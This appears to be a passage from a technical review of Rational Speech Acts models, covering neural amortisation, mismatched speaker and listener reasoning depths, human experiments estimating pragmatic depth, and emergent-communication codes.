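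Vogel and colleagues tested the network on 1,206 problems from games that strict best responses resolve completely within two rounds. It was right on 91% of the problems that literal meaning settles, 85% of those like "mustache" and 59% of those like "glasses". A network trained only on the literal problems solved all of those, so learning the harder problems had interfered with the easy ones. In the three-face game, the network reached 70% on "glasses", and further repetitions did not remove the difficulty. The training procedure can therefore add rounds of recursion that the network fails to learn.

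In the work on regular expressions, by contrast, every round of training computes S1 from a true-or-false table, and only the candidates in the table change. Accuracy rose over several rounds and then levelled off, and five rounds on 1,024 patterns each worked better than one round on 5,120. The explicit depth was the same throughout, so the gain came from better alternatives.

With a true-or-false lexicon and a single message, a fixed ranking of the objects can replace the recursion exactly. Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, prove that in this case a listener at any given depth ranks the objects in the same order for every message. In the three-face game, L1's order is M, then GM, then HG, so L1 can cross out the faces that the message does not fit and pick the highest-ranked one left. The order is fixed because each round only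 multiplies whole rows and whole columns of the lexicon, and the accumulated column factors give the ranking. With a graded lexicon, the nonzero entries within a row can differ, so the order can change from message to message.

When users give several examples in turn, the ranking is only approximate. Pu and colleagues replayed examples that people had given to an explicit L1 in two programming tasks. The better of their two rankings found 87% and 68% of the targets, compared with 92% and 82% for L1 and 15% and 13% for L0. That ranking ran over 100 times faster than L1.

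### Which depth the training fixes

Once the lexicon is fixed, one can still choose the recursion depth at test time. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) describes RSA as an anytime algorithm, meaning it yields a usable speaker or listener after any round, and treats the number of rounds as a parameter.

A lexicon trained through L1 also allows this in principle, since L0 and L2 need only the same table. But training fits the lexicon to one depth, so any mismatch with the real speakers distorts the learned word meanings. If the speakers in the three-face game are S2 and the learner trains through L1, the lexicon absorbs the extra round of reasoning. The learner settles on 0.40 for HG on hearing "glasses", the same false meaning that a literal learner gets from S1. If the speakers are literal, the error goes the other way. Training through L1 assumes that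 a speaker who means HG prefers "hat", so the lexicon can explain why "glasses" is still common for HG only if the word fits HG almost exclusively. L0 and L2 inherit these errors, even though L1 predicts the training games well.

A high α makes it riskier to change the recursion depth after training. At McDowell and Goodman's α of 8, L1 raises the lexicon's cross-ratios to the eighth power. An L2 on the same lexicon would raise them to the 64th, turning small errors in the lexicon into near-certain wrong answers. McDowell and Goodman compared only L0 and L1, so the effect of training through more rounds on their tasks is unknown.

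Training fixes the depth of an amortised network. White and colleagues' speaker is an S1, and making it an S2 would require retraining it with L1 as the internal listener, which brings back the shortlist that amortisation was meant to remove. Vogel and colleagues' procedure avoids the shortlist. Saving the networks from every repetition would give one listener per level, but each would be a separate network. As a compromise, White and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar situations the speaker go back to explicit reasoning with the listener it learned from.

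## Pairing speakers and listeners of different depth

The recursion depends on each agent being right about how its partner reasons. S2 can leave a word out because it expects L1 to work out the rest, but this fails if the listener is L0. Naszádi and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in their 2024 simulations by pairing S1 and S2 speakers with L0 and L1 listeners. They expected pairs to communicate and learn best when the speaker was matched with the listener it reasons about, which is L0 for S1 and L1 for S2.

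### When a speaker drops a word

Each image in the game shows one object in one of six colours and five shapes, with a random position, size and rotation. A message names the colour, the shape or both, which gives 41 possible messages, few enough for the speakers to apply the speaker rule exactly. The speakers know the true lexicon, while the listeners are networks that learn theirs by playing. The rationality parameter α is 1, and each word carries a penalty of 0.6. In the hard version, five images are in view and their features are correlated, so images share colours and shapes more often and single words are more often ambiguous.

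With a cost of 0.6, a second word multiplies a message's weight by e^(−0.6), about 0.55. When two words would identify the target for certain, a single ambiguous word is better only if it gives the target a probability above 0.55. In the opening example of a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, now with two-word messages allowed, L0 gives the red circle a probability of 0.50 on hearing "red", so S1's best message is "red circle". L1 gives it 0.57, so S2's best message is a single word, "red" or "circle".

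Naszádi and colleagues' average message lengths imply the same shift. With five images, S1 used two words in 24% of messages and S2 in 9%. With four images, the shares were 14% and 2%. A speaker that sampled messages from the α = 1 rule at this cost would use two words at least 21% of the time, so the speakers in the experiment evidently always sent their highest-scoring message.

If the listeners also had the true lexicon, the missing words would not lower L1's win rate in the opening example. With S1, both L0 and L1 would win every game. With S2, an L1 that picks the most likely object would still win every game, but L0 would have to guess whenever the target was the red circle and would win 83% of games.

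### Listeners with a learned lexicon

Naszádi and colleagues first trained an L0 listener on easy games, which had an S1 speaker, three images and no correlation. The listener reached 91.2% accuracy on these games. The team then tested it in the hard game, both as L0 and as L1, which adds one round of recursion to the same lexicon.

| Listener | With S1 | With S2 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 85.5% | 80.5% |
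| L1 | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Both listeners did best with S1. With S2, L0 scored 5.0 points lower and L1 scored 4.4 points lower. This contradicts the matching hypothesis, which predicts that L1 should do better with S2 than with S1. The results are consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, that reasoning helps the listener more when the speaker relies on it. L1 outscored L0 by 0.7 points with S2, a statistically significant difference, but by only 0.1 with S1, whose messages leave little ambiguity to resolve. Naszádi and colleagues used one fixed random seed throughout, so their significance test does not cover differences between training runs.

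They attribute the loss to the listener's imperfect lexicon, because a longer message gives such a listener more information. In the opening example, a modest error is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the network rates the square as the better example of red, so that L0 gives the red square 60% and the red circle 40% on hearing "red". L1's inference from the unsent word "square" then only cancels the error, leaving L1 almost evenly split but slightly favouring the square. If the speaker had said "red circle", the second word would have ruled out the square however the network interpreted "red".

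Accuracy does not measure the benefit of S2's shorter messages. With five images, S2 used about 15 fewer words per 100 games, and L1 won 4.4 fewer of those games. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a failure matters. The penalty of 0.6 per word represents how S2 weighs brevity against success only for a listener that shares its lexicon.

### Learning from a speaker who says less

In a second experiment, the listeners learned their lexicons in the hard game, some training as L0 and others through L1. Each listener kept its training level at test time, and the test speaker was always S1.

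| Listener | Learned from S1 | Learned from S2 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| L1 | 84.8% | 83.2% |

Training through L1 raised the score by 4.1 points whichever speaker the listener learned from, and learning from S2 lowered it by 1.6 points whichever listener did the learning. The two effects add up, whereas L1's advantage would be larger after learning from S2 if matching depths mattered here. Naszádi and colleagues again explain the 1.6 points by message length, since the listener learns about both the colour and the shape of the target from a two-word message. They compare this to language teaching, where beginners benefit from simple, explicit speech.

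The design favours S1, because an L1 that learned from S2 is tested with an unfamiliar speaker. The experiment does not measure how well that listener would do if it stayed paired with S2.

The training games affected the score more than either agent's depth did. Paired with S1 on this same test, the L0 that learned from easy three-image games scored 85.5%, 4.8 points above the L0 that learned from the hard game and slightly above the best listener in the table.

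Naszádi and colleagues found the clearest support for matching when they trained all four pairings in environments of increasing difficulty and then tested every listener as L1 with S1. The L0 that had learned from S1 and the L1 that had learned from S2 performed equally well. A learner that models the speaker's reasoning can therefore make up for terse training data, though L1 learned even more from S1 than from S2. L1 learners also reached good accuracy sooner than L0 learners, with the largest gap early in training.

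### Assuming too much or too little

A listener can also misjudge a speaker. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this problem for a robot that learns what a person wants by watching a demonstration. This has the structure of a reference game in which the person's objective is the target, the demonstration is the message, and the robot is the listener.

Their chain starts from a literal person, the counterpart of S0, who pursues the objective without thinking about the robot. The literal robot assumes the person is literal. The pedagogic person chooses demonstrations to inform the literal robot, and the pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. So even the literal robot reasons about the person's behaviour, and the pedagogic robot reasons one round deeper.

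In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show this. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely beforehand and the robot sees someone on the pavement. The literal robot assigns probability 2/3 to grass being forbidden, while the pedagogic robot is certain of it. The pedagogic robot is therefore overconfident with a literal person, and the literal robot is too cautious with a pedagogic one.

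Milli and Dragan prove that the overconfident mistake is the worse of the two in any game where both players receive the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic person, so this pair does at least as well as the pedagogic person with the literal robot.
2. The pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot, so this pair does at least as well as the literal person with the literal robot.
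3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal person, so this pair does at least as well as the literal person with the pedagogic robot.

The pair in which the robot assumes too much depth therefore ranks last, and the pair in which it assumes too little ranks second. The proof holds for any kind of human irrationality, as long as each deeper person does at least as well as the shallower one with the robot the deeper person adapts to. It also holds for any two neighbouring levels of the chain.

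The result may look like stronger guidance than it is for a robot that does not know which kind of person it is dealing with. It compares pairs with different people in them, and the pedagogic person is the better teacher. The ranking does imply that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. The literal robot does worst with the literal person, and the pedagogic robot does no better, and possibly worse, with that same person. Which robot does better on average depends on how common each kind of person is and how serious each mistake is, which the ranking does not measure.

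The argument also applies with the speaker in the robot's place. It predicts that Naszádi and colleagues' four pairs will rank, from best to worst, S2 with L1, S1 with L1, S1 with L0 and S2 with L0. Their measured accuracies were 81.2%, 85.6%, 85.5% and 80.5%, respectively. The speaker who assumes too much (S2 with L0) does come last, 5.1 points behind the speaker who assumes too little (S1 with L1). But S2 with L1 comes third instead of first, because S2 is the best response to an L1 with the true lexicon, and the actual L1 had a learned one. S2 also takes into account the cost of words, which accuracy doesn't measure.

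The guarantee can also fail for speakers who choose loosely. In the three-face game at α = 1, S2 did slightly better with L0 than S1 did. In the balanced two-object game at α = 0.8, each deeper speaker did worse than the speaker one level shallower when paired with the same listener.

### Literal robots and people who teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each participant moved through a small grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In one condition, participants had only to score well. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's later score would add to their own bonus. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours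 and to loop over safe tiles. The robots inferred the rules from the routes, using models of literal and pedagogic people whose settings earlier researchers had chosen to match human demonstrations.

As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Contrary to the theory, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot even with the teachers, though its lead was not statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. The unexpected result therefore came from the difference between real teachers and the model.

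Some teachers behave literally, which explains part of the difference. The literal model fit 89.7% of the literal participants better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the teachers better. When simulated teachers were pedagogic 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

In a second simulation, each person could follow either of the two models on each action. An even mixture fitted the teachers best overall, and the pedagogic robot reached 97% with it. When each person had a separate mixture, the robot's result fell to 90%, so variation between people lowered the result more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

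But 90% was higher than the literal robot's accuracy in these simulations. Mixed levels alone therefore cannot explain why the literal robot did comparably well with real teachers, and Milli and Dragan conclude that people also deviate from the model in ways nobody has identified. They see robustness to these deviations as the main reason to prefer the literal robot. The evidence comes from one grid task and one model of teaching, so how far it extends to language is uncertain.

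As a remedy, Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more accurate model of people, the even mixture. It predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They explain how this can happen with an example that has two possible objectives, A and B, and three demonstrations. The first demonstration occurs only with A, the second with either, and the third only with B. In a set of nine observations, the second demonstration comes once from A and twice from B.

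| Model | Second demonstration, given A | Second demonstration, given B | Third demonstration, given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the nine observations four times as probable as model 2 does, because it correctly predicts how often the third demonstration occurs. But that demonstration points to B under either model, so the extra accuracy doesn't help with inference. On the ambiguous second demonstration, model 1 favours no objective, while model 2 favours B, which is right two times out of three. Model 2 therefore gives the true objectives a joint probability of 4/27, against 1/8 for model 1. (Milli and Dragan print 8/81 for model 2, which would reverse their conclusion.) Similarly, in a reference game, a speaker model can predict most messages well and still be less useful for interpreting the ambiguous ones, which are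 the only ones where the listener needs it.

### Other studies that cross the levels

Few studies vary the depth of both partners, and apparently none from 2025 or 2026 does so for neural speakers and listeners in a reference game. The closest recent work uses language models in games without messages. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, 2026) gave two agents built on Llama 3.3 70B a reasoning order of 0, 1 or 2. An order-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning, while order-1 and order-2 agents predict the move of a partner one order below their own.

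In their simplest game, two agents chose between two options in each of 15 rounds and scored 5 points whenever their choices differed. Each agent remembered only its partner's last move, and the game started from a failed round. Pairs one order apart scored the maximum of 75, and all other pairs scored 0. Two order-1 agents, for example, each expect the other to switch, so both repeat their last choice and fail again. The pattern was similar when the agents had to pass each other on a grid. Pairs one order apart finished in about six to eight steps, and most others reached the 30-step limit without finishing.

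The penalty for mismatched pairs shrank when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random. These pairs then scored between 40.5 and 66.0, while one matched pair, orders 1 and 2, scored only 46.5. So precise matching matters most when few joint choices succeed and both agents reliably carry out their plans.

This deadlock has no direct counterpart in the reference games above. Speakers and listeners alternate along the chain L0, S1, L1, S2, so a speaker and a listener are never at the same step. Three of Naszádi and colleagues' four pairs are neighbours in the chain, and the fourth, S2 with L0, is three steps apart. That pair did worst, but it was only 0.7 points behind S2 with L1, a much smaller drop than the collapse that Mu and colleagues found.

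An older simulation does include messages, although its agents are not neural networks. In *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game*, by De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), a sender moves a token on a three-by-three grid to tell a receiver where to put its own token. The agents start without a shared code. Order-0 agents learn only from which messages worked. Higher-order agents also reason about their partner, and fall back on a lower order when it predicts better. The table gives the average number of failures before a pair could communicate every goal. The first number in each cell is for senders who prefer short messages, and the second is for senders who prefer short routes that cross the receiver's target tile.

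| Sender | Receiver of order 0 | Receiver of order 1 | Receiver of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
| Order 1 | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
| Order 2 | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

An order-1 receiver helps greatly because it can infer that a new message means a new goal, since the sender would have reused any message that already worked for an old one. With that receiver, moving the sender from order 0 to order 1 raises the number of failures from 49 to 139. The two order-1 agents interfere with each other, as in Mu and colleagues' games. Order 2 has its full benefit only when the sender's routes cross the target tile. The receiver can reason from that habit much as it would from a lexicon, so an order-2 sender can choose a route that an order-1 receiver will interpret correctly the first time.

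Extra depth in a teacher can also make messages clearer instead of shorter. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, paired each of two kinds of neural teacher with each of two kinds of neural learner in a simulated block-stacking task. The pedagogical teacher earned a reward when its goal could be inferred from its movements. The pragmatic learner earned a similar reward for its own movements, which trained it to infer goals better without modelling the teacher's level. This pair learned faster than the standard pair, especially from few demonstrations. In a smaller experiment, *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), learners always learned faster from the pedagogical tutor, and the pragmatic learner had an advantage when the tutor was pedagogical.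 These teachers had no reason to be brief, whereas Naszádi and colleagues' S2 used its deeper model of the listener to use fewer words.

Recent work by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, varies only the speaker. Its 96 participants played a reference game with an S0 and an S1 partner. In two thirds of cases, S0's ambiguous messages referred to the object that pragmatic reasoning favours, so people who assumed too much depth still made the best available choice. They kept choosing that object, but with less confidence.

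*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) penalized wrong assumptions about the speaker. Language models built block structures from instructions that sometimes omitted a colour or a number. One speaker left out only what the context supplied. For the other, the guess suggested by the context was right in only 4 of the 12 instructions with omissions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each clarifying question deducted 5. Asking therefore gives a higher expected score when a guess is less than 75% likely to be right, so the best strategy is never to ask the first speaker and always to ask the second.

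None of the three models asked many more questions of the unreliable speaker than of the reliable one. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either and built 73.1% of structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about 12 questions of each and built 85.6% correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 of the reliable speaker and 9.5 of the unreliable one, and built 89.4% correctly. In a version without questions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported lower confidence in their answers to the unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions, so they detected the difference between the speakers but did not use it to decide when to ask.

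## How deep people reason, and how a listener can estimate it

Naszádi and colleagues could set the reasoning depth of every agent in their simulations, but a network that talks with people has to estimate how deeply they reason. It needs separate estimates for people as speakers and as listeners, because reference games with human players suggest that people reason further when they speak than when they listen.

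### Fitting the average answer

One way to measure depth is to run the recursion at several depths and values of α and see which listener comes closest to people's average answers. Zaslavsky and colleagues did this with answers Vogel and colleagues had collected online for the three-face game. They assumed equal priors and no penalty for using any message. L1 at α = 0.9 matched best, with a correlation of 0.98. The fit generally improved over the first few rounds of recursion and then got worse, which they say agrees with Frank and colleagues' (2018) earlier RSA work on the same data.

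The best depth depends on the speaker rule, though. The rate-distortion variant, whose speaker also favours messages it already uses often, reached a correlation of 0.97 with α = 1.2 and five rounds. One round under one rule and five under another describe nearly the same answers, so the number of rounds does not directly count the steps people take when they reason.

High correlations are also easy to get in this game, because five of the nine cells in its table are 0 or 1 for any listener who respects literal meaning. Over the whole table, even L0's probabilities correlate at 0.97 with those of L1 at α = 0.9.

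An average can also hide differences between people. For the message "glasses", L1 at α = 0.9 gives GM, the face with glasses and a mustache, a probability of 0.59. People would match that average if each of them chose GM 59% of the time, or if 18% of them always chose it and the rest tossed a coin.

### A literal listener with preferences

The original evidence for RSA came from a game in which each participant saw a single trial. L1's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.99. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that pragmatic reasoning could single out one object in only about 17% of those trials. In most of the others, either the word already identified the object or no amount of reasoning could.

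Sikos and colleagues compared L1 with a simpler model, a literal listener with a prior, which considers only the objects that the word fits and chooses among them according to how much each one stands out. To measure the prior, they told some participants that a speaker had said something incomprehensible and asked which object he meant. Other participants played the speaker or the listener. After exclusions, the first experiment had 3,374 participants, who each completed one trial.

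The simpler model predicted listeners' choices significantly better than L1, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 after excluding the cases where both models predicted 0% or 100%. Some of L1's accuracy also came from the prior. In one type of scene, listeners saw two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word was "blue". Reasoning about the speaker favours the boots, because "mitt" would have identified the mitt. But 79% of listeners chose the mitt, which 69% had also chosen without hearing a usable word. When Sikos and colleagues replaced the measured prior with equal priors, L1's predictions for scenes like this correlated with people's choices at −0.99.

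The critical scenes had the same structure as the red circle, red square and blue circle. With a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot in view, "blue" should refer to the blue boot. Listeners chose the blue boot 49% of the time when they heard "blue" and 46% of the time when they heard "boot", so they were guessing.

The speakers in the same experiment said "mitt" for the blue mitt 94% of the time and "green" for the green boot 90% of the time. For the blue boot, they said "blue" 32% of the time and "boot" 68%. With equal priors, a listener who knew these habits would give the blue boot a probability of 84% on hearing "blue" and 87% on hearing "boot". The messages therefore carried information that the human listeners did not use.

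In a second experiment, which used only critical scenes, listeners showed a little more pragmatic reasoning. With the same kind of pictures, they chose the blue boot 64% of the time on hearing "blue", but only 45% of the time on hearing "boot". Across the colour-word trials, L1 fitted listeners' choices better than the literal listener did. Sikos and colleagues conclude that listeners in one-shot games rarely take the speaker's choices into account.

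Every object in the experiment's scenes has exactly two words that are true of it, so a listener who reasons about S0 gives the same answers as L0. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish these two kinds of shallow listener, and its literal baseline covers both.

### Sorting people one by one

Franke and Degen could distinguish them because some of their objects had only one available word. Their game showed monsters and robots with hats or scarves, and the speaker could name two kinds of monster and two colours of hat, but not "robot" or "scarf". Each participant played 66 rounds, of which 12 required a simple inference and 12 a complex one.

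- In a simple round, the message might be "red hat", with a robot and a green monster both wearing one. The robot has no other available word, so reasoning about S0 is enough to favour it, as with "mustache" in the three-face game.
- In a complex round, the message might be "green monster", with one green monster in a red hat, another in a blue hat, and a robot in a red hat. This is the same problem as "glasses" in the three-face game. L1 favours the monster in the red hat, but a listener who reasons about S0 can only guess.

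Listeners chose the target in 77% of simple rounds and 57% of complex ones. Speakers, who faced corresponding problems, chose the best message in 82% of simple rounds and 53% of complex ones. A model with a single S1 speaker and a single L1 listener, a little noise and a measured prior reproduced these averages with a correlation of 0.997.

Individuals differed from this average. Franke and Degen fitted a model in which each participant has a fixed type, and estimated how common each type is. Listeners could be L0, speaker-based (reasoning about S0) or L1. Speakers could be S0, S1 or a deeper type that reasons about the speaker-based listener. About 84% of speakers were S1, 12% were S0 and 4% were the deeper type. Only 14% of listeners were L1.

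The listener data were about 36 billion times more probable under a model that allowed any mixture of listener types than under one in which 95% of listeners were L1. The speaker data, however, were about four times more probable under a model with 95% S1 than under the open mixture. Fitting the pooled listener data with a single L1 gave an α of 1.6, but when Franke and Degen allowed several types with a shared α, it rose to 5.9. Some of the apparent randomness in listeners' choices therefore probably came from differences between people.

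The mixture also explains the low scores in complex rounds. If 14% of listeners always find the target and the other 86% guess correctly half the time, the average is 57%, which is what Franke and Degen observed. Listeners who reason this shallowly would also look literal in Sikos and colleagues' critical scenes, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Most people speak as S1, so a network that interprets them should reason about S1, as L1 does, even though most human listeners don't. A network that speaks to people should not assume that they listen as L1, which favours S1 over the terser S2. These results come from online games with pictures and a few fixed messages, and people may reason more in conversation.

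### Right answers without the reasoning

These estimates treat a correct choice as a sign of reasoning, but people can also choose correctly without it. Mayn and Demberg showed that the monster and robot pictures inflated scores in simple rounds, because some people chose the target for superficial reasons such as its resemblance to the message. With plain coloured shapes, more people fell into the literal group and fewer into the speaker-based group.

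*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, by the same two researchers, repeated the game with coloured shapes and a much larger sample. They sorted listeners into three groups by their scores, and the groups roughly matched the three types of listener.

| Type of listener | Monsters and robots (51 people) | Coloured shapes (254 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (L0) | 30% | 34% |
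| Speaker-based | 56% | 26% |
| L1 | 14% | 40% |

The L1 group was now the largest. The change in pictures may not explain the whole difference, because the two columns come from different statistical methods and the smaller sample has a wide margin of error. Even so, a designer cannot treat the share of listeners who reason like L1 as a constant.

At the end of the game, participants explained their choices in one simple and one complex round. Among those whose explanations the researchers could classify, 82% of the literal group and 79% of the L1 group gave explanations that fitted their scores, compared with only 44% of the speaker-based group. Another 27% of the speaker-based group had guessed in both rounds, so their good scores on simple rounds were probably luck. The remaining 29% reasoned correctly in both, and may have worked out the complex rounds only late in the game.

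No one in the speaker-based group mentioned how many words a literal speaker could have used for each object. Those who reasoned correctly in the simple round considered what the speaker would have said if they had meant the other object, as an L1 would. Mayn and Demberg therefore treat the speaker-based listener as a description of which problems people can solve, not of how they solve them.

People who scored better on tests of logical reasoning, or on tests of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, chose the target in the game more often. The researchers found no effect of working memory.

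In *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026) defend the theory by proposing that people can reason about a speaker who reasons, but start with strategies that take less effort and turn to more demanding ones when experience gives them a reason to. This would explain why people mostly guess in one-shot games and do somewhat better over many rounds. Simulations of such players reproduced the gradual improvement and the differences between individuals seen in earlier experiments. In a preregistered experiment, participants who persisted longer in searching for a solution reasoned more pragmatically, as predicted, although some of the data did not match the simulation's exact predictions.

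If this is right, depth can change during a game, and Franke and Degen's assumption of a fixed type is only an approximation. They found no sign of learning over their 66 rounds, but the larger study with coloured shapes found a very small improvement.

### Models written by AI agents

Researchers devised the models described so far. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) let AI agents look for better ones. In their system, Auto-Psych, one agent writes programs that predict people's choices and another looks for patterns that the best program misses. The system then chooses the scenes that best distinguish the competing programs and shows them to people online.

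For reference games, the agents first produced ten starting models from about 50,000 published trials, including those of Sikos and colleagues and of Mayn and Demberg. The researchers added the standard L1 and L2 to these. Three separate runs then collected new answers from 1,659 people. A final preregistered experiment with 1,108 people compared the best new model from each run with the best of the ten starting models. Two of the three new models predicted people's choices significantly better.

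The best model overall was an L2 with added mechanisms. It has a prior that favours objects with more features. When a word fits three or four objects, the model also favours those with the fewest or the most features over those in between. It has 17 parameters, compared with at most seven for the ten starting models. When Prystawski and colleagues removed its mechanisms one at a time, the first five removals made almost no difference, but further removals soon worsened the fit.

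These results are weak evidence that people reason to depth 2. The preregistered test did not compare a plain L2 with a plain L1, so the winning model's advantage may come from its additions rather than its depth. The reference-game models also used the same parameters for every participant. A single L2 with graded probabilities may fit well because it resembles the average of many people who reason to different depths.

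### Depth as a hidden variable

The alternative is to let the depth vary and learn how it is distributed. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* does this with the number of rounds, β, which the model never observes directly. The speaker's overall probability of sending a message is a weighted average over depths:

S(u|m) = Σ_β p(β|η) · S_β(u|m)

Here S_β is the speaker at depth β, and p(β|η) is the probability that a player from a given group reasons to that depth. Each group has its own parameters η. The listener's formula is the same, with L_β(m|u) in place of S_β(u|m). Training adjusts the depth probabilities and the neural lexicon together to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

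Suppose a group of listeners in the three-face game uses L0 60% of the time, L1 30% and L2 10%. At α = 1, a listener who hears "glasses" assigns GM a probability of 0.50 at L0, 0.60 at L1 and 0.69 at L2, so the group's average is 0.55.

The recursion computes the shallower agents on the way to the deepest one, so the only extra work in summing over many depths is multiplying the stored tables by their weights and adding them. The same holds for any method that improves an answer step by step, with each step taking a fixed amount of work.

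To check that the method could recover known depths, the researchers first simulated five agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze. The method estimated these depths almost perfectly. A rival model that explained the same behaviour by varying α gave all five agents about the same value. Planning less is therefore different from making random errors, at least in a task where the two have different effects.

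They then applied the method to the colour game corpus, using a listener network that receives all three colours as input. They grouped games by difficulty, or grouped pairs of players into six skill levels by how often each pair won. The table shows how often each model predicted the colour the speaker meant and, in a separate experiment, the colour the human listener picked.

| Model | Speaker's target | Listener's pick |
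|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 for everyone | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| Depth 1 for everyone | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| Depth 1, α inferred by skill | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| Depth inferred by skill | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| Depth 1, α inferred by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Depth inferred by difficulty | 82.7% | 82.1% |

The gains in finding the speaker's target are small. The test set held a tenth of the 46,994 rounds, so 0.1 percentage points is about five rounds. Inferring depth by skill finds the target in about 33 more rounds than the literal listener does, while inferring depth by difficulty does worse than using no recursion. Recursion adds little partly because the literal network, like Monroe and colleagues' S0, already receives the context.

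Recursion helps more in predicting what the human listener will do. L1 beats L0 by 1.4 points, and inferring depth by skill adds another 1.3.

The estimated depths form a clearer pattern than the accuracies. When the researchers grouped games by difficulty, the model's estimates included non-literal speakers only for the hardest games. When they grouped players by skill, the model estimated that the weakest were all literal speakers and the stronger ones were a mix of literal and pragmatic speakers. The estimates of α showed no comparable pattern. The pattern in depth fits Duff and colleagues' idea that people reason further when a task motivates them to. But a win rate depends on both players, so a careful speaker paired with a careless listener ends up in a low-skill group, and the estimates don't show how deeply any one person reasons.

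### Estimating one partner

A new speaker's own reasoning depth is more useful to a listener network than the average for a group. The network can use Bayes' rule to estimate that depth from the speaker's messages if it finds out the target after each round, but the evidence builds up slowly.

Suppose a listener in the three-face game has to work out whether its partner is S0 or S1. At α = 1, the two differ only when the target is HG, the face with a hat and glasses. S0 then says "hat" half the time and S1 says it two thirds of the time, so each "hat" for HG multiplies the odds in favour of S1 by 4/3 and each "glasses" multiplies them by 2/3. If the partner is S1, the listener needs an average of about 53 rounds with HG as the target, or about 160 rounds in all, to move from even odds to 20 to 1. At α = 4, S1 says "hat" for HG 94% of the time, and the listener needs about 19 rounds in all.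 Pairs in the colour game played 50 rounds, which is one reason it makes sense to pool players into groups there.

Listeners can do without those rounds if they know what kind of speaker they face. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* describes an earlier experiment in which the researchers told participants that the speaker was a simple computer program and explained how it chose its messages. The program was a literal speaker, but a listener applying Bayes' rule to its messages would still favour the target in simple rounds by two to one. Participants instead interpreted the messages literally.

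So people adjusted to the speaker's presumed ability by giving up the inference, not by switching to a different model of the speaker. This is further evidence against the view that the speaker-based group reasons about S0. If people take a neural speaker for a simple program, they may also read its messages literally, and could then have to guess the meaning of an ambiguous message that they would have understood from a human.

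## Recursive reasoning between agents that learn their own code

Almost all the agents so far took their word meanings from people, either through training data or through a lexicon that researchers wrote. Agents can also start with no word meanings. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the usual setup. A sender network turns the target into a string of symbols, a receiver network reads the string and scores the candidates, and both earn a reward if the receiver picks the target. The symbols acquire meaning because training reinforces whatever pairings of strings and objects happened to succeed. The result is a lexicon, so the recursion can run on it as on any other, but its gaps depend on the games that produced it.

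### How the code becomes ambiguous

Kang and colleagues (2020) trained a speaker network and a listener network on pictures of single objects in eight colours and five shapes, placed at random on a background of changing colour. The two networks received different views of the target, so they could not simply compare pixels. In each game, the speaker drew a message at random from its current probabilities, and the listener chose between two objects. After a success, the training algorithm (REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method) raised the probability of the message and the choice that led to it. An extra term in the training objective kept the agents from settling too early on a few messages. Training ran for a million games.

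The resulting code mostly described colour, with a little information about position. Nearly every yellow or white target got the same message, "okccc". This cannot be due to a shortage of messages, because a 17-symbol alphabet allows 1.4 million five-symbol strings.

One cause is that the speaker network receives only the target as input. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, such a speaker cannot adapt its message to the particular distractors, so it can only learn messages that work against distractors in general. In these games, a message about colour usually did. Only about 200 of the 1,000 test games paired objects of the same or similar colours. The speaker and listener won 53.0% of those and 90.1% of all games, so they must have won about 99% of the rest. Even a perfect way to separate similar colours would have added less than ten points to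 the average reward. The improvement is also hard to find by trial and error because a new message earns no reward until the listener has learned to interpret it.

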